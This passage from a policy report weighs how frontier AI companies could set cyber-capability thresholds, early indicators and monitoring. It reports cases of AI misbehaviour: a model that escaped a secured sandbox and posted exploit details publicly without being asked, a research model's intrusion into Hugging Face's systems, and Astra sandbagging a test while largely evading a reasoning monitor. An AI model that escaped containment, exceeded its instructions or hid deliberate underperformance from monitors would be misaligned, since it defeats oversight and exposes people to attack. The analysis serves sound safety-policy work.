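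A sudden jump in a test score can come from gradual improvement on the individual steps. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to break into a target. If it completes each step 73 per cent of the time, it will break in about 4 or 5 per cent of the time, similar to Sol's rate. At 92 per cent per step, it will break in about 43 per cent of the time, close to Astra's rate. Real attacks don't divide so neatly into steps, but the example suggests that testers should measure the steps as well as the final result.

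ExploitBench gives partial credit for up to 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. ExploitGym gives no partial credit, so a model that almost succeeds every time gets the same score as one that never comes close. Partial credit is a better early indicator until a model passes every stage, as Astra did.

OpenAI's High rating was an early indicator for the Critical level. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating in February 2026 and declared Astra Critical on 1 September, about seven months later. A company that needed six months would have had just enough time. If the research model behind the July intrusion had already reached Critical, the company would have had too little time.

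### Near misses

A near miss avoids the main weakness of a proxy because it happens in a system people use. For example, the warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion were more specific than any benchmark score. A rule that automatically stopped the tests after such a sign would not have needed a forecast or an estimate of the model's overall ability.

But the number of near misses is a poor measure of capability, because it also depends on what a model tends to do. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, yet success on Sandbox Bench rose tenfold from Sol to Astra. A company that counted only near misses would have relaxed just as its models became more capable of causing damage.

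The count also depends on how many incidents the company notices. Suppose monitors catch 90 per cent of one model's 100 incidents, but only 30 per cent of its successor's 150. The count falls from 90 to 45, although misbehaviour has increased by half. When testers asked Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

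This probably doesn't explain most of the fall in flags. In a separate sabotage test, a monitor that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught almost every attempt. Still, a falling count is reassuring only if the company can show that its monitors work as well as before. Tracking a model's ability to evade monitoring as a separate measure, as Kaplan suggests, would help. Near misses are most useful for deciding whether to stop a particular test or repair a particular system, and a company can act on one without waiting for a trend.

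### When companies have a reason to change the score

Once a number determines whether a company may continue, the company has a reason to improve the number instead of reducing the danger. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it would assign zero probability to any word containing that letter. A rule that forbids low perplexity would always allow such a model.

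An auditor would notice a missing letter, but subtler changes are harder to judge. A company might train a model to fill in gaps instead of predicting the next token, and it would be unclear whether this was a trick or a real improvement. Zach Stein-Perlman thought it would be easy to make perplexity worse with only trivial damage to the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures are even easier to manipulate. Both could be right, which is a good reason for outsiders to measure perplexity on text the company hasn't seen.

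A company can also comply honestly with a limit and still undermine its purpose. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models pursuing unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could also invent better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once it was lifted. Larsen and colleagues accept this danger, but argue that the delay does harm overall only if the later acceleration outweighs the time gained. They conclude that a perplexity limit would be better than nothing but worse than the alternatives.

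One alternative is to measure how companies use their computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and limit the share that goes to making models more capable. They think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat, but this estimate hasn't been tested against a company trying to do so. Larsen also helped write both analyses, so the preference for this method isn't independent support for it.

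The method also needs a definition of capability research that companies can't avoid by renaming their projects. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. That preference is sensible for an early indicator too, as long as responding to a false alarm causes little disruption.

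The incentive to manipulate a measure depends on what it triggers. If low perplexity forced a company to stop training, the company could save billions of dollars by manipulating the score. If it only required the company to run more tests and prepare safeguards, cheating would save much less and would deprive the company of information it needs. Perplexity is therefore more promising as a reason to start preparing than as a limit on development. The company would still need separate tests after reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

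## When would other wordings have triggered in 2026, and at what cost?

On the public evidence from 2026, a threshold that required success against every hardened target would not have triggered by early December. A threshold based on early warning signs would have triggered in February, almost seven months before OpenAI declared Astra Critical. But triggering that early has drawbacks, including false alarms and slower access for people who defend computer systems.

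### Five versions of one threshold

Suppose five versions of a cyber threshold all lead to the safeguards that OpenAI requires at the Critical level. A hardened product is the current, fully patched version of a widely used product with its normal protections on. A model counts as breaking into one if it finds an unknown flaw and uses it to take control, with no human help after the first instruction.

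- Every target: if the model breaks into all 20 hardened products on a list chosen by outsiders, the company must apply the safeguards within 14 days.
- A stated share: if the model takes full control in at least half of the 41 test cases in ExploitBench, the company must apply them within 14 days.
- One target: if the model breaks into at least 1 of the 20 listed products, the company must apply them within 14 days.
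- Absence not shown: unless the model has failed against 59 hardened products in a row, the company must apply them within 14 days of first using it internally.
- Early indicator: if the model passes all three of the tests that OpenAI used in February as warning signs of High cyber capability, the company must apply them within 90 days.

As calculated earlier, if 59 attempts in a row fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is no higher than 5 per cent. The 90 days are a little over twice the 38 days between OpenAI disclosing the July incident and restarting its largest training run.

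| Version | Earliest public evidence in 2026 | What the evidence was | First OpenAI model to meet it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every target | None by early December | Astra solved only 86 of 226 FrontierCyber tasks | None | Inference, since nobody has run this test |
| A stated share | 22 May, Claude Mythos Preview | Full control in 21 of 41 cases | Astra, 1 September, and possibly Sol in June | Published score |
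| One target | 7 April, Claude Mythos Preview | Exploits for every major operating system and browser | Astra, 1 September, and arguably Sol or the July research model | Inference, assuming the list includes one of these products |
| Absence not shown | 5 February, GPT-5.3-Codex | No hardened targets in OpenAI's own published tests | GPT-5.3-Codex | Inference |
| Early indicator | 5 February, GPT-5.3-Codex | Passed all three tests | GPT-5.3-Codex | Published result |
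| OpenAI's actual threshold | 1 September, Astra | Exploits for a hardened browser and operating system, among other results | Astra | Published decision |

These versions benefit from hindsight. ExploitBench was new in the spring, so nobody could have put it in a threshold in January, and Mythos Preview reached the 50 per cent mark by a single case. Only the early indicator uses tests and pass marks that a developer was already using, although OpenAI added new scenarios to one of the tests for the February release. It is also much easier to choose those tests as a warning of Critical capability now that we know what followed.

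### Why the versions give such different dates

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the three February tests: professional-level hacking challenges, attacks on web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not performed consistently enough. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent on the web applications, up from 87 per cent, and solved 80 per cent of the network scenarios, up from 53 per cent.

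OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026), but the company said it had no definitive evidence of this. The outside tests were also ambiguous. In Irregular's three groups of challenges, the model scored 86, 72 and 53 per cent, while the older GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100, 80 and 53 per cent. Either the February rating was a false alarm or OpenAI should have given the older model the same rating.

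Neither possibility means that GPT-5.3-Codex was close to Critical. OpenAI noted that its simulated networks didn't represent hardened targets, and the model solved none of the long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench. The absence-not-shown version would have triggered anyway, because nobody had shown that the model would fail against hardened products. Unlike the one-target version, it doesn't let a company avoid the safeguards by running no tests.

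GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found flaws and parts of exploits in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, but didn't produce a complete exploit by itself "under the conditions tested". OpenAI therefore kept it below Critical. But even if the two browsers are typical products, failure on both rules out only success rates above about 78 per cent. Under the absence-not-shown version, Sol would have needed Critical safeguards before the July intrusion.

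Sol probably met the one-target version under the definition of "hardened" used here, but a different definition could change that. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports low success rates on FrontierCyber, but says each success compromised a current, commonly used system. It adds that GPT-5.5, the previous generation, had already identified the most severe flaws. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that Sol couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets.

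The first public evidence about the research model behind the July incident came on 21 July, ten days after its agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. A one-target threshold would have triggered too late unless OpenAI had deliberately tested that model against hardened products before the incident.

Whether the stated-share version would have triggered depends heavily on which sample the company chooses. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview took full control in 21 of the 41 ExploitBench cases, or 51 per cent. On ExploitGym, it succeeded in 157 of 898 tasks (OpenAI later used a set of 869), or 17 per cent, when it had to use the intended flaw. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level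 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 52.4 per cent. A 50 per cent threshold would therefore have triggered for GPT-5.4 on the institute's tasks, but not for the more powerful Mythos Preview on ExploitGym.

A threshold based on a share should state the number of attempts as well as the sample, because the number of attempts can affect whether it triggers. Mythos Preview's 21 successes came from two versions of the test with three trials each. In the standard version alone, it took control in almost half the cases, which would not have been enough to trigger it.

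### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a check it had not done for any earlier model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available.

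Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The model also built an exploit on its own that let an attacker take full control of a server running the FreeBSD operating system without logging in. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

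Those testers also found that Mythos Preview couldn't complete a simulated attack on an industrial control environment and found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). Anthropic treats these results as a lower bound, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. But under the every-target version, either failure could have kept the model below the threshold, even though it had exploited every major operating system and browser.

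In a related incident during Anthropic's own tests, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape from a secured computer and contact the researcher. The model gained broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few services, then emailed the researcher as instructed. Without being asked, it also posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites. It did not access its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems, but the escape was an early sign that ordinary test environments might not contain such models.

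Anthropic restricted access because the abilities that help defenders find flaws would also help attackers exploit them. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It wanted to develop safeguards on a less dangerous model before making models this capable widely available.

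No formal cyber threshold required Anthropic to restrict the model. In a footnote, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, it assessed risks from known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

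This is good evidence that a company can act early without a threshold. But Anthropic could have chosen differently without breaking its policy, and another company might have done so. If Anthropic had used OpenAI's Critical threshold and read it as loosely as OpenAI did for Astra, Mythos Preview would probably have met it on 7 April, 147 days before OpenAI's declaration. This is an inference because Anthropic never assessed the model against OpenAI's wording.

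A developer could also treat a competitor's result as an early warning about its own next model. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI previewed Sol on 26 June, 80 days after the Mythos announcement, and described it as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. If OpenAI had set a 90-day deadline on the day of the announcement, 7 April, the deadline would have expired five days before the July intrusion began.

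### The measured cost of monitoring

OpenAI provides the clearest figure for the resources safeguards need. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it monitors (running a model, as opposed to updating its weights). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes this as a fifth of the machine, but the percentage applies only to the monitored work. If half of a company's computing went to that work, monitoring would add about 10 per cent to the total.

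Under the early-indicator version, OpenAI would have had to start this monitoring by 6 May, 93 days before it required the monitoring for all tool use by Astra. The extra monitoring would have used as much computing as about 19 days of the activity being monitored. That is substantial, but acting late also hurt OpenAI, which reported "great cost and delays" to its research that summer. It hasn't published a figure for those delays, so we can't say which burden would have been larger.

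The monitoring might also have covered the model behind the July intrusion. Constantin reports that the monitoring wasn't running on that model because, by Pachocki's account, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. An early indicator based on previous models would not have depended on that estimate.

Testing costs less than many of the safeguards. Anthropic spent roughly $20,000 testing OpenBSD. At that rate, testing 59 products would cost about $1.2 million, excluding the experts who supervise the tests and check the results. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours on graphics chips to look for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, which is the same as running about 80 chips for a year. For a company training frontier models, neither amount is a strong reason to avoid an early trigger.

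### False alarms and delayed defence

A false alarm slows legitimate work, and security work is especially vulnerable because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also interrupt tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity, or long-running agents. It has not said how often this happens, so we can't tell from the tenfold increase how much useful work the safeguards stop.

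OpenAI initially gave full access to Astra's cyber abilities only to a small group that included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). The company considers sales of defensive security tools a critical source of revenue, so the restriction also had a commercial cost. When the US government asked for a limited preview of Sol, OpenAI complied but complained that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders".

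This is a serious objection to restricting a model for months because of a weak warning. It was less persuasive for Mythos Preview in April, when maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws Anthropic had found. More users would have found more flaws, but maintainers were already struggling to fix the ones already reported. Wider access would have helped companies check their private software, which Anthropic couldn't examine, but it would also have helped attackers find unpatched flaws.

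### Competitors and repeated alarms

A company that acts early may lose customers to a competitor that waits. In February, Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause. It argued in its revised policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", as Axios reported.

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the British institute's tests, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview. It was also the second model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that the institute saw this as a sign of a broader trend.

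These results support Anthropic's concern about competition, but restricting Mythos Preview could still have been useful. GPT-5.5 came with its own safeguards, and the ExploitBench results available in May showed no other model close to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Even a lead of a few weeks lets defenders repair some systems first. But the restriction would have protected people for longer if other developers had adopted the same trigger.

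Repeated alarms may also make people less willing to respond. Under the absence-not-shown version, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 family would probably have triggered Critical safeguards before Astra. If each alarm had stopped development for two months and staff had seen no sign of danger, they would have had good reason to doubt the next one. Managers might then have weakened the rule or looked for reasons not to apply it.

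There is little direct evidence that false alarms have made staff at AI companies take later alarms less seriously. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert in June, but that doesn't show that earlier false alarms caused their decision. The risk is still plausible enough that a company should record how many alarms turn out to be real. It shouldn't count an alarm as false just because no harm followed, since the safeguards may have prevented the harm.

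### Smaller responses to weaker evidence

Most of these costs are much lower if an early trigger leads to a small response. Suppose one alarm in ten is real. If every alarm causes a halt that costs $1 billion, the company spends $9 billion on false alarms for each real one. If it instead spends $50 million on monitoring and further tests after each alarm, and halts only when those tests confirm the danger, the false alarms cost $450 million. A cheaper response also gives staff less reason to ignore the next alarm.

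Developers already vary access in this way. In February, OpenAI let ordinary users do some security work but required frequent users of its riskier functions to verify their identity. It later offered different levels of access to GPT-5.5, with stronger checks for users who wanted fewer restrictions. Since October, Anthropic has had three levels of access for security professionals. Sol's users can send a blocked request to a less capable model. Astra's monitor can sometimes pause a task for the user to review instead of ending it.

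Four of the five versions could trigger different steps, but the every-target version would have no useful role. If a model passed the February tests, the company would start monitoring and work on stronger safeguards. If the company couldn't show that a model was unable to break into hardened products, it would isolate the model's tests and limit its most dangerous functions to vetted users. A single successful break-in would trigger the full Critical safeguards. Success against half of a fixed sample would stop the largest training runs until outsiders had reviewed those safeguards.

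Under this arrangement, the company could have used February's weak evidence without treating GPT-5.3-Codex as a Critical model. Defenders could have kept most of their access while the company investigated.

Graded responses also have weaknesses. The first steps have to include monitoring and isolation inside the company, because limits on customers would not have stopped the July intrusion. A company might also stay on the least restrictive step while the evidence gets stronger. To prevent this, each step needs its own number and deadline, and the company should have to explain publicly why it hasn't moved to the next one. A sudden jump in ability, like Mythos Preview's in building exploits, could also carry a model past several steps at once.
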